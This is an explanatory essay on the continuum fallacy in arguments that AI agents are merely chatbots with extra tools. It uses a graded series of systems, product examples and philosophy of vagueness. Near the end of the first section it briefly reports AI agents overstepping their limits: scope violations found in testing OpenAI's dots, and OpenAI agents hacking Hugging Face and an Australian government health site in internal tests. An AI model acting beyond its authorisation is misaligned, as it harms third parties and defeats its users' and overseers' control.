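# The continuum fallacy in arguments that AI agents differ only in degree from chatbots

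## From chatbot to agent in small steps

The continuum fallacy is the mistake of concluding that two things do not differ because no sharp line separates them. For example, a man who stops shaving in January looks different by March, even though nobody can name the day he acquired a beard. The same reasoning appears in debates over whether the AI agents that companies now sell are something new or only chatbots with extra tools. Engineers can build nearly everything between a program that answers questions and one that runs somebody's inbox overnight, and they have already built most of it. Some people take that as a reason to think that the two ends are the same sort of thing.

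### Chatbots, tool calls and the loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, roughly a word at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, and a November 2025 TRT World news explainer described the result as "a kind of word completion", however human it may sound. A chatbot, in the strict sense, is a language model that answers a user's messages with text and does nothing else. Aalto University's course material *From Chatbots to Agents* illustrates the limits of this with a request for the current time, which the model can only guess because it has no clock.

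A tool call lets the chatbot check a clock. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines a tool call as a response from the model that triggers a tool to run. The model writes a request in a format that the surrounding software recognises, naming the tool and giving the details it needs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which continues from there. The model still produces only text, but software now acts on some of that text, often before any person has read it.

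An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out successive actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next. This cycle is the agent's loop, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or a preset limit. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Elsewhere, Willison quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that at each step the agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings, such as what a search or a program returned, to judge its progress.

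Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight* includes preparing for tomorrow's meetings, which a person can do with either a chatbot or an agent. With a chatbot, the user opens the calendar, copies tomorrow's entries, pastes them into the chat and asks for a briefing. The reply might point out that two meetings overlap and that one of them is with a supplier the entries don't describe. To learn more about the supplier, the user finds the old emails and pastes those in too. To resolve the clash, the user writes to the supplier.

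With an agent, the user types one sentence. The model calls the calendar, and the entries show the overlap and the unfamiliar name. It searches the user's email for that name and finds a message in which the supplier offers to meet on Thursday instead. It calls the calendar again, finds Thursday morning free, accepts the offer and writes the briefing. The user never mentioned Thursday. The agent checked that day because of the supplier's email, and a different email would have led to a different next step.

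### Eleven systems in a row

These two ways of doing the job are very different, but a designer could get from one to the other gradually. Consider eleven imagined systems, S0 to S10. Each system after S0 can do everything the earlier ones can, and either can do a little more or needs a little less from its user.

| System | What it does | With tomorrow's meetings |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Answers in text | Summarises the entries that the user pastes in |
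| S1 | Searches the web when told | Looks up the supplier at the user's request |
| S2 | Decides when to search | Looks up the supplier because the name is unfamiliar |
| S3 | Runs code in a sealed environment | Runs a short program that checks the pasted entries for overlaps |
| S4 | Reads the user's files | Opens the calendar and the old emails itself |
| S5 | Drafts changes that the user applies | Writes an email proposing a new time, which the user sends |
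| S6 | Makes changes after approval of each | Sends each email once the user has agreed to that email |
| S7 | Makes changes after approval of a batch | Lists all the emails and calendar changes, and goes ahead after one "yes" |
| S8 | Makes changes and reports afterwards | Moves the meetings, then tells the user |
| S9 | Works for days and directs other agents | Rearranges a month of meetings, leaving travel and rooms to other agents |
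| S10 | Runs continuously and starts work unasked | Spots the clash a week ahead and settles it before the user has looked |

Developers do work in increments like these. Anthropic's guidance for engineers starts from a language model with search, tools and memory, and adds complexity until it reaches autonomous agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) focuses on one part of the series, the user's role. It takes a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and describes how the same agent would handle it at five levels of autonomy, with the model's capability held constant. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of the model's capability. The series changes both, along with several other things, and whether agency forms a single scale is a separate question.

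### Where current products fall

ChatGPT was close to S0 when OpenAI launched it in 2022. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe features that now span much of the series. In the ordinary chat tab, GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still using tools, which puts it at S2 or a little beyond. Since 27 October 2026, users on every plan have been able to connect an iCloud account so that ChatGPT can find their emails and update events in their calendars. Finding emails is at least S4, and updating events is higher. Some subscribers can also have several agents work in parallel on parts of one task, still in the chat tab, which is close to S9. People who say they only use the chatbot may be using almost any of these features.

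Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, covers S6 to S8 with one setting. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program in manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (S6). In plan mode it researches the job and writes a proposal, and the user can start the whole plan with a single approval (S7). Another mode lets it edit files in its working folder, so the user can review the changes afterwards (S8, for those files). In auto mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and recent versions start in this mode unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise.

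The always-on agents announced in September and October 2026 are at the far end. They are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) gives the example of a dot that notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval without being asked. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Claude Duet watches the user's connected apps all day but asks permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. Shivam's *Meta's Muse AI agent can book, buy, and browse for you* (2026) reports that Muse also pauses before sending an email or making a purchase.

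So these products start work as in S10 and ask for consent to sensitive actions as in S6. Any placement is rough, and users can shift it, because the owner of a dot writes the rules on what it may do alone. Most people probably remain nearer the lower end. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* put ChatGPT at over 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, against more than 35 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's products for longer tasks.

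### Small steps and distant ends

Suppose that moving one meeting means writing to twelve people. At S5 the user presses "send" twelve times. At S6 the user presses "approve" twelve times, which hardly seems a momentous change. At S7 the user sees the same twelve emails in a list and presses "approve" once. At S8 the user sees the list after the emails have gone out, which is convenient for a routine change of time. In Claude Code, pressing Shift and Tab once switches from manual approval to automatic acceptance of file edits. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study in which experienced users relied more on automatic approval, although they also interrupted the program more often when something looked wrong.

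Other neighbours are just as close. A web search is the same search whether the user asked for it (S1) or the model thought of it (S2). Even the step to S10, which sounds like the largest, is modest from an engineer's point of view. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep. It wakes when an event or a timer triggers it, does some work, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. It runs the same loop as other agents, and much of what makes it "always on" is an inbox for events, some timers and a memory that carries over between runs.

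Specialists disagree on where in the series the word "agent" begins to apply. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who has worked on AI assistants for decades, complained to TRT World about companies that call any computer action "agentic", even looking something up on the web. His objection would keep the label off S1 and S2. Among the definitions that Lassiter and Bent collect, OpenAI's requires a system to accomplish tasks independently, which S8 does and S5 does not. Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own processes and use of tools, which S2 arguably does in a small way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for use inside a large company, allows for borderline cases: systems at the second of its five capability levels "may qualify" as agents, and those at the third are "unequivocally" agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that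 send email and run commands, adopts a working definition and does not enter the debate over the boundary. Milind Tambe, who has researched agents for three decades, recalled to TRT World that there was "not a perfect dividing line" in the 1990s either, and that the word seemed useful nonetheless.

S0, a text-only chatbot, can mislead people, sometimes badly, but a person has to read the text and act on it before anything further happens. S10 may have answered the supplier, moved the meeting and paid a deposit before its user wakes up. It can also fail in ways that S0 cannot, such as by going beyond what its user has authorised. S0 can't do this because it only writes replies and has no authority to act. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*, OpenAI tested its own agent, dots, before release and found some of these scope violations of moderate severity, but no severe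 ones.

Business Standard reports a more serious case from internal testing, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Australian government health website. This is quite good evidence that systems towards the upper end of the series can do things that S0 cannot do at all, though it is poor evidence of how often a product on sale will misbehave.

### The argument and its two directions

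The argument from the series fits in two lines:

> No sharp line separates a chatbot from an AI agent.
>
> Therefore no real difference separates them.

The series makes the premise look true, or nearly true. The conclusion still does not follow, just as it does not follow for the beard. Many people accept the premise without drawing the conclusion, and someone who says only that chatbots shade into agents by degrees has made no mistake.

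Those who do draw that conclusion take it in one of two directions. The downward use is to argue that agents are no more worrying than chatbots. People who argue this start from S0, which most people are used to, and add one ability at a time. No single addition seems worrying, so they conclude that S10 is as harmless as S0, and that agents need no special precautions because they are just chatbots with some software plugged in.

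The upward use of the argument is meant to show that chatbots, or tools, are already agents. It starts from S10, which nearly everyone would call an agent, and removes one ability at a time without reaching a point at which agency disappears. If the argument is right, it also applies to tool AI, meaning AI that informs or assists people who then decide and act themselves. That would undermine the hope of avoiding the dangers of agents by building only tools, because every tool would be an agent.

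People can use the lack of a sharp line between chatbots and agents to justify extending their calm about chatbots to agents, or their alarm about agents to chatbots. The lack of a line gives no reason to prefer one conclusion over the other.

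## Why a missing line does not show a missing difference

### The beard in the logic textbooks

The inference from "no sharp line" to "no real difference" has been in logic textbooks for most of a century. Walton (1996), in *The Argument of the Beard*, reports a search of more than two hundred of them, nine of which discuss it under the name "argument of the beard". The earliest of the nine is *Straight and Crooked Thinking* (1930), by the psychologist Robert Thouless. His example is an opponent who asks whether a man with one hair on his chin has a beard, then whether a man with two hairs has one, and so on. The answer is plainly "no" each time. Anyone who says "no" at twenty-nine hairs and "yes" at thirty looks silly, because one hair can't make the difference between a bare chin and a beard, yet a man who keeps gaining hairs does end up with a beard.

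Thouless thought this argument "would take in no reasonable person" as long as it was about beards, but he worried about subjects on which people have stronger feelings. In politics, he often heard people attack the distinction between workers and capitalists by asking whether a working man with £25 in the bank was a capitalist.

Thouless advises people faced with this argument to insist that the difference is real, and to point out that by the same reasoning there would be no difference between hot and cold. He lists the demand for a sharp definition as a separate trick. When the facts have no sharp boundaries, he recommends refusing to give a formal definition and making the meaning clear in some other way. Someone pressed to define "agent" could describe S10 instead.

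Monroe Beardsley, whose textbook Walton quotes, put the argument most compactly. A large difference of degree consists of many small differences of degree, and therefore it is "not large at all". By the same reasoning a marathon is not far, because each stride is short. The premise is true of every large difference of degree, so if the inference worked, no difference of degree could ever be large. (Beardsley called this the black-or-white fallacy, a name that most other textbooks keep for the opposite error of treating a graded matter as all-or-nothing.)

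In his 1980 textbook, Edward Damer uses the name "fallacy of the continuum" and traces the mistake to a common phrase, "it's only a matter of degree". People who say that chatbots and agents differ in degree may well be right, but they are wrong to add "only" if they mean that the difference is unimportant. Baths at 38°C and 80°C differ only in temperature, but the second would severely burn the bather.

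Not everyone who understates a difference commits this fallacy. One textbook illustrates the fallacy with a joke attributed to Marshal Tito, that America and Yugoslavia had similar political systems because America had two major parties and Yugoslavia had one. Walton objects that the joke just treats an important difference as a small one, with no continuum or missing cut-off point. Somebody who calls an agent a chatbot with one extra feature may be making the same mistake, which we can check by looking at what the feature does.

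### Govier's four lines

Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, set out the reasoning line by line and called it the fallacy of assimilation. Slightly reworded, it runs:

The continuum fallacy starts with a case (a) that has the property P, followed by a series of cases (b) to (n), each differing from the one before it only by an amount x. Each difference of x is insignificant on its own. The fallacy is to conclude from this that all the cases have P equally.

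To apply this to the eleven systems, let P be "safe", as shorthand for "fit to use without special precautions":

The continuum fallacy can begin with a safe system, S0, and a series, S1 to S10, in which each system differs from the one before it by one small change. The fallacy is to conclude that S10 is as safe as S0 because each change is insignificant in itself.

The same reasoning can run in reverse, from "S10 is an agent" to "S0 is just as much an agent".

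Line 3 is about each change on its own, and line 4 is about all ten together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) quotes two cases from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A dieter doesn't care about the difference that one chocolate will make, and someone with an unwelcome task never minds whether it gets done today or tomorrow. Both are right about each decision, but after a year the dieter is heavier and the task is still not done.

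Line 2 has a weakness too. Govier's x is one fixed amount, such as a hair or an ounce, so anyone who accepts one step has a reason to accept them all. But the steps from S0 to S10 change different things. S1 adds a search tool, S2 lets the model make a decision, and S8 removes the user's chance to refuse. Someone can agree that the step from S1 to S2 is trivial without agreeing to anything about the step from S7 to S8. Strictly, the series doesn't meet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for a sorites, which require an ordering along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, as height does for "tall". So anyone who argues from S0 to S10 has to defend ten separate claims, which line 3 presents as one.

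Govier identifies four types of argument that people have called slippery slopes, and contends that two of them need involve no logical error. Some slopes are about causes. A critic might say that people who get used to approving changes in batches will stop reading the batches, and that companies will then drop the approval. Evidence can count for or against this forecast, such as the Anthropic study in which experienced users relied more on automatic approval. Other slopes are about precedent. A critic might say that a regulator who exempts S7 will struggle to explain why S8 is not exempt. A critic can make either argument without claiming that S10 and S0 are the same.

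### Two cases, a series and a paradox

Walton uses an imaginary couple to separate three arguments that textbooks tend to mix up. Bruce and Wilma are arguing about abortion, and Bruce holds that a fetus is a person only in the third trimester. Wilma compares the fetus on the day before the third trimester with the same fetus a day later, finds no significant difference, and concludes that Bruce's line is absurd. Walton calls this the argument of the beard, which needs only two cases, one on each side of a proposed line.

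Bruce replies that everyone has to draw the line somewhere. Wilma then asks him to agree that if the fetus is a person on day 30 of the third trimester, it is a person on day 29, because one day makes no significant difference. If he agrees, she can repeat the argument for each earlier day back to fertilisation. Walton calls this a sorites slippery slope.

Bruce could just as well hold that agents begin at S8, where the system acts before the user has seen what it will do. Wilma's two-case reply would be that S7 and S8 send the same emails and make the same calendar changes, and that the user just reads the same list a minute later with S8. This is a fair challenge, but even if it succeeds, it defeats only Bruce's line at S8. The boundary might be somewhere else, or there might be a range of borderline systems with clear cases on either side. To show more than that, she needs the slope argument,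 in which Bruce agrees that S10 is an agent, so S9 is, so S8 is, and eventually so is S0.

Walton's own version of the slope has a more modest conclusion. The arguer starts from a clear case and moves through the grey area one case at a time. If the other person can't say where to stop, the arguer may conclude that a case on the far side of the grey area could have the property, for all anyone can prove. Walton regards this as a reasonable way to shift the burden of proof. Wilma would have shifted the burden to Bruce, but she would not have shown that S0 is an agent.

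The heap is the oldest of the three arguments. Philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC, and the word "sorites" comes from the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't, and so on up to a million. Each step looks faultless but the conclusion is false, so the argument is a paradox. Walton treats it as a logician's model of how slippery slope arguments work, which people seldom use to persuade anyone. Greek Sceptics, however, did use it against the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

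Walton's labels are also awkward, as he partly concedes. Thouless's own example proceeds hair by hair, so it looks more like a slope than a comparison of two cases. Pulling hairs from a chin is also no different from pulling them from a scalp. Walton accepts Damer's "continuum" as another name for the beard.

### When it is fair to call a word vague

People apply words by means of criteria. This system sends emails that nobody has checked; any system that does that is an agent; therefore this system is an agent. Walton describes two ways to attack such a criterion. The argument from vagueness is:

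> Someone classifies a thing by a property too vague for the precision the classification requires. Therefore we should reject the classification.

The argument from arbitrariness is:

> Someone classifies a thing by a property in a way that is arbitrary.
>
> Therefore we should reject the classification.

Walton gives two critical questions that the person under attack can ask in reply to the argument from arbitrariness. Is the criterion really arbitrary? If it is, is that a sufficient reason to reject it?

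Suppose a company requires its security team to approve every AI agent. The developer of S5, which drafts emails for the user to send, can fairly complain that "agent" is too vague to settle whether the rule applies, but the developer of S9 can't, because S9 is an agent on any reading of the word. Whether the word is precise enough therefore depends on the system being classified as well as on the word itself.

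Suppose the company gives in and rewrites the rule to cover any system that can send more than five messages a day without approval. Somebody then asks why the limit is five and not six. The answer to Walton's first question is that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The answer to his second is that this is no reason to reject it, if the company needs some number and five is about right. Ward Fearnside's textbook, which Walton also surveys, compares such limits to the minimum age for a driving licence, which is arbitrary but not unfair.

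A determined opponent can keep objecting, calling the word vague until somebody makes it precise and then calling the precise version arbitrary. Walton thinks both attacks are legitimate in principle and often useful. He also thinks a speaker can reasonably keep a criterion while admitting that it is vague, or defend a cut-off while admitting that it is arbitrary.

He declines to say exactly when the attacks become fallacious. His most definite suggestion is that they do so when one party presses so aggressively that the other has no chance to ask the critical questions. That seems incomplete as a guide to arguments about agents, because a patient and courteous person could answer every question and still conclude that S10 is no different from S0. It is more useful to look at the arguer's conclusion. The vagueness of "agent" may be a reason to object to a rule that uses the word, but it can't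 establish that S10 is no different from S0, which is a claim about the systems themselves.

### The premise that the argument needs

The two-line argument, from "no sharp line" to "no real difference", is not valid as it stands. A premise that would carry someone from S0 to S10 is:

> If S(n) is safe, so is S(n+1).

Here n can be any number from 0 to 9, so this is ten conditional statements, starting with "If S0 is safe, so is S1". If we start from the premise that S0 is safe and apply the conditionals one after another, we conclude that S10 is safe. This reasoning holds if all ten conditionals are true.

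Anyone who concedes that there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe systems seems also to have conceded the step premise, that if a system is safe, so is its neighbour. If that premise were false at any step, a safe system would have an unsafe neighbour, and the boundary between them would look very much like a sharp line.

The ten conditionals favour neither end of the series, because "If S4 is safe, so is S5" is equivalent to "If S5 is unsafe, so is S4". Together they imply only that S10 is safe if S0 is, and that S0 is unsafe if S10 is. Anyone with good grounds for thinking that S0 is safe and S10 is not has equally good grounds for thinking that at least one conditional is false.

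Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, gives the example of a thin man who weighs 100 pounds. If every thin man remains thin when he gains an ounce, this man will still be thin after gaining 6,400 ounces, or 400 pounds. She reports that philosophers generally agree the argument shows the principle about ounces to be unacceptable. She adds that rejecting the principle does not solve the paradox without an explanation of how the principle can be wrong when nobody can point to the ounce that made the difference.

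### How theories of vagueness block the conclusion

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen hold that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that people cannot know where they are. On this view, one of the ten conditionals is false. Perhaps S6 is safe and S7 is not, but nobody could ever know this. Williamson argues that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Even supporters grant that this is hard to believe. If epistemicism is true, the continuum argument fails, because people's inability to find a line does not show that there is none.

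Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden boundary. On their view, ordinary usage leaves the meaning of a vague word partly undecided, and people could make it precise in several acceptable ways. Suppose usage leaves open whether the last safe system is S4, S5, S6 or S7. A sentence is true if it is true on all four options, and false if it is false on all four. "S0 is safe" is true, and "S10 is safe" is false. "If S4 is safe, so is S5" is false if the last safe system is S4 and true on the other three options, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for the conditionals that link S5 to S6, S6 to S7 and S7 to S8. The argument fails because it needs all ten conditionals to be true, and these four are not.

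Every way of drawing the line has a last safe system, so supervaluationism counts "there is a last safe system" as true, even though no particular system comes last on every way of drawing it. Critics say that this brings back the sharp boundary the theory was meant to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require some particular system to be the last safe one. Critics also point out that "borderline" is itself vague, since it isn't obvious that the doubtful cases begin at exactly S5.

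Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). As we move up the series, "this system is safe" might gradually become less true. Each conditional is then nearly true, which is why people accept it, but the small shortfalls add up.

The philosopher Diana Raffman suggests that the step premise is tempting because people confuse it with a weaker principle that is true. Under the weaker principle, two neighbours should get the same verdict when someone considers them as a pair. This does not support the conclusion, which is about S10 considered by itself. Her suggestion fits how people encounter new software. They compare each version with the one they used last week, and hardly anyone compares it with S0.

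### Ten steps at 0.9

The degree version needs a rule for scoring conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rules of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz as a standard choice. In his system a conditional is wholly true if its second half is at least as true as its first. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by however much truth is lost between the two halves:

> truth of "if A, then B" = 1 − (truth of A − truth of B)

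Suppose that "S0 is safe" is true to degree 1 and that each of the ten conditionals is true to degree 0.9. Then "S1 is safe" must be true to at least degree 0.9, because a larger drop would put the first conditional below 0.9. "S2 is safe" must be true to at least degree 0.8, and the guaranteed minimum keeps falling by 0.1 per step until it reaches 0 at S10. Premises that are all true or nearly true are therefore compatible with a wholly false conclusion. Smaller steps only delay this, since a thousand conditionals, each true to degree 0.999, also bring the minimum down to 0.

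The 0 is only a lower bound, so "S10 is safe" might still be true to some high degree. Anyone who thinks so can try to show it by studying S10, but they can't infer it from the safety of S0.

The steps needn't be equal either. Suppose nine of the conditionals are true to degree 0.98 and the one linking S7 to S8 is true only to degree 0.6. The nine lower the floor by 0.02 each, or 0.18 in total, and the other lowers it by 0.4. The floor at S10 is then 0.42, and most of the loss comes from a single step. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the example shows why it matters whether the steps in a series are alike.

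Degree theorists disagree about whether to call the argument valid. If an argument is valid when wholly true premises guarantee a wholly true conclusion, this one is valid but fails because its conditionals are not wholly true. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. On that definition the argument is invalid, since its least true premise has a degree of truth of 0.9 and its conclusion may have a degree of 0.

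Many philosophers reject the theory. They ask what it means for a sentence to be 0.9 true, and why 0.9 rather than 0.88. They also doubt that all cases can be ranked. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, it may be that neither is redder than the other.

Readers who share these doubts can treat 0.9 as a degree of confidence instead. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the ten conditionals, and treats them as independent, should be only about 35 per cent sure that all ten are true. (If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent.) The conditionals together therefore give poor support for S10, even though each seemed likely on its own.

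Arguing about agents does not require a settled theory of vagueness. Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists disagree about what a borderline case is, but they all accept that S0 is safe, that S10 is not, and that nobody can say where the change happens.

### Doing without vague words

A more radical reply is that the words "agent" and "chatbot" are at fault and should be dropped. Some philosophers have taken similar views of vague words. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell regarded vagueness as a defect that an ideal language would not have, and held that logic did not apply to vague words. W. V. Quine thought that giving up vague words would be a loss, but that the "sweet simplicity" of classical logic justified it. Peter Unger went further, accepting some versions of the paradox as sound and concluding that words such as "heap", "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing. If the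 same is true of "agent", nothing is an agent, and there is no difference between agents and chatbots to worry about.

A more practical version comes from a New Statesman essay on the poverty line, which it calls "a gratuitously manufactured discontinuity in a continuous reality". It argues that income varies continuously, and that sorting people into those above and below the line throws away most of the information. By analogy, a careful engineer would stop asking whether something is an agent and instead record which tools it has, how much money it can spend, and how long it runs before a person checks its work.

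Replacing vague words with precise descriptions is good advice, but it doesn't support the continuum fallacy. Replacing "poor" and "rich" with weekly incomes of £90 and £9,000 leaves the two people as far apart as they were. An engineer who described S0 and S10 in full, without using the word "agent", would have two very different descriptions. She would also find it hard to avoid vague words altogether, since "checks", "tool" and "work" are vague as well.

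Unger's position is harder to accept. The paradox can be built by adding grains to a non-heap or by taking them from a heap, and accepting both arguments leads to contradiction. Unger therefore accepts only the arguments that deny that anything is a heap, and rejects those that assume something is. The same reasoning would presumably apply to "safe", which is no more precise than "agent". Anyone who used it to dismiss worries about S10 would then have to stop calling S10 safe.

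In *The Word Turned Upside Down*, a review of a book on deconstruction, the philosopher John Searle (1983) gave a well-known answer to people who demand sharp lines. He attacked an assumption he attributed to Jacques Derrida, that a distinction isn't really a distinction unless it can be made rigorous and precise. Searle replied that a distinction is still a distinction when it allows for marginal cases. Some works, he noted, may be neither clearly fiction nor clearly non-fiction, and a good theory should leave them indeterminate, because they are. Such works give us no reason to doubt that *Middlemarch* is fiction and a telephone directory is not.

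Searle himself worked this way in his account of promising. As *Deconstruction and Speech Act Theory* explains, he deliberately set aside "marginal, fringe, and partially defective promises" and gave rules for the explicit, normal ones. The same work links this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that some concepts have "blurred edges". No single feature is common to all games, yet people know that chess is one.

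Derrida confirmed that he held the assumption Searle attributed to him, at least for theory and concepts. He had a case, because some concepts do have to be exact. A definition of "prime number" that left a few numbers undecided would be a bad definition, and mathematicians would fix it. But whether a concept needs that precision depends on what people use it for, and most concepts outside mathematics work without it. Someone deciding whether to let a program run their inbox overnight does not need to know whether S5 counts as an agent.

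Searle's remark removes an objection to the distinction between chatbots and agents, but it doesn't show that the distinction is a good one. A sharp line wouldn't show that either. Astrology, for example, draws an exact line between Leo and Virgo, yet babies born on either side of it are much the same.

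## What counts as a difference of kind

### Four meanings of "a real difference"

Someone who says that AI agents are "really different" from chatbots, or "different in kind", may mean any of four things.

People who say that agents differ in kind from chatbots may mean that there is a sharp boundary, so that in a series running from chatbots to agents, one system is the last chatbot and the next is the first agent. Whole numbers divide just as sharply into odd and even, with nothing in between.

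People who say that agents differ in kind from chatbots may mean that agents have a property chatbots lack. For example, the agent S10 can send an email that no person has read, while the chatbot S0 can't send email at all.

People who say that AI agents differ in kind from chatbots may mean that there is a threshold effect, which is a marked change in how a system behaves when a gradually changing quantity passes some value. For example, a lake stays liquid as it cools from 8°C to 4°C, but its surface freezes if it cools a few degrees more.

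People who say that AI agents differ in kind from chatbots may mean that the difference in degree is large enough to justify treating the two differently. A glass of wine and three bottles contain the same kind of alcohol, but a doctor would worry much more about a patient who had drunk the three bottles.

If no sharp line separates chatbots from agents, the claim about a sharp boundary is false, but the other three claims may still be true. S7 is a borderline case of a system that sends unread emails, because a user who approves forty of them with one keystroke may not have read any. That doesn't make S0 or S10 a borderline case. A lake freezes from its edges inward, so on some days it is hard to say whether it has frozen over, but it still behaves very differently in January and July. The claim that S10 has far more of something than S0 doesn't require a line at all.

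Much of the continuum fallacy's appeal comes from switching between these meanings, because it is often easy to show that there is no sharp boundary and much harder to show any of the other claims.

### Adler on degree and kind

The philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished differences of degree from differences of kind in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about how humans differ from other animals, and again in *Intellect* (reissued in 2020). Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as two runways differ in length. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none.

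Adler adds that one such property is enough to make two things different in kind, even if they have much else in common. An agent and a chatbot may run on the same model, write in the same style and make the same mistakes about history, and still differ in kind because only the agent can spend money.

Adler then divided differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a critical discussion of the book, quotes his definitions. A superficial difference in kind comes from an underlying difference in degree, with one thing above and the other below "a critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". Ice, water and steam differ in this way, because they are the same molecules moving at different speeds. No such threshold adequately explains a radical difference in kind. Adler thought that human conceptual thought was radically different from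 anything in animals, and he admitted in *Intellect* that he couldn't confidently name another example in nature.

It is hard to say which label fits S0 and S10. An agent's ability to finish a long job might depend on a threshold in how reliable its model is, which would make the difference superficial. But S0 has no email tool because nobody connected one, and no continuum explains that. Taken literally, Adler's definition makes the email tool a radical difference, like the one he saw between humans and apes, which seems much too strong a label for a plug-in. Economos raised this problem more generally. No two physical objects are in the same place at the same time, so by Adler's definition every object differs radically in kind from every other. She suggested that he could avoid this by restricting which properties count.

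Both labels describe what explains a difference, not how much it matters. The difference between ice and water is superficial in this sense, but it matters to someone crossing a frozen lake.

Adler's 1966 lecture *The continuity of nature, part 1* also describes merely apparent differences in kind, which arise when two things differ only in degree but the cases between them happen to be missing. For example, blacking out some bands of a rainbow makes the remaining colours look like separate things. On Adler's reading of Darwin, species look separate because the varieties between them died out.

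If every company withdrew its versions of S1 to S9, leaving only S0 and S10 on sale, hardly anyone would call the two products the same. S0 would still only write replies, and S10 would still move meetings overnight. If they would be really different then, they are really different now, because withdrawing the versions between them changes neither one.

The same lecture contains a better argument for the other side. Adler held that intermediates are always possible between things that differ in degree and never between things that differ in kind. If he was right, a genuine intermediate between a chatbot and an agent would show that the two differ only in degree.

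Adler's definition works for a property like being odd, which a number either has or lacks. Economos observed that such properties tend to be formal, and that Adler's own applications were looser. By his definition, she wrote, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. People can also describe the same fact either way, depending on which difference they want to show. They can count the tools that S0 and S10 can each use, which gives a difference of degree, or ask whether each can use any, which gives a difference of kind.

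Beach's *Are Differences-of-Degree Compatible with Set-Theoretical Thinking?* gives a more useful definition here. Two values on a scale differ in kind when they have different causal properties. On this definition, a warm bath differs in kind from a scalding one. Whether S0 and S10 differ in kind then depends on what each can cause, however many systems lie between them.

### Chains that die out and chains that don't

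Epidemics are a good example of a threshold effect, because the arithmetic is simple. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. One case leads to R cases in the next round, R × R in the round after that, and so on, so the expected total is:

> 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Call this total T. Each of the R people infected by the first case starts an outbreak of their own with the same expected total, so T = 1 + R × T. When R is below 1, this gives:

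> T = 1 / (1 − R)

If R is 0.5, the expected total is 2 cases. If R is 0.9 it is 10, and if R is 0.99 it is 100. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a case, the step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five, and the slightly smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. If R is 1 or more, each round is on average at least as large as the one before, and the expected total is infinite.

Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, use this formula for the average size of an outbreak when R is below 1. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* describes such outbreaks as chains that inevitably go extinct, and gives monkeypox and Nipah virus as examples. An outbreak with R above 1 may also die out if, by chance, the first few people infect no one. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's model, an outbreak that starts from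 a single case dies out with probability 1/R, so half of them die out when R is 2. The others grow until something the formula leaves out stops them, such as a shortage of people who can still catch the disease.

Physicists use the same reasoning for nuclear chain reactions, in which a splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. In a reactor running steadily, each split causes exactly one more on average. The reaction dies out if the average is lower and grows if it is higher.

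The threshold at R = 1 is exact, but an outbreak's chance of escaping extinction rises only gradually above it. The chance is zero at 0.99, about 1 per cent at 1.01 and 50 per cent at 2. Someone who compared each value only with its neighbour might never notice this large change.

The arithmetic could apply to S9, which directs other agents. Let R be the average number of new agents that each agent starts to help with its part of the job. A job involves two agents on average when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R reaches 1, the average has no limit unless the developer sets one, for instance by capping the budget. A developer who raised R from 0.5 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1 would see the average rise from 2 to 2.5, 3.3 and then 5. Those results would give little reason to worry about the next two steps, to 0.9 and 1.

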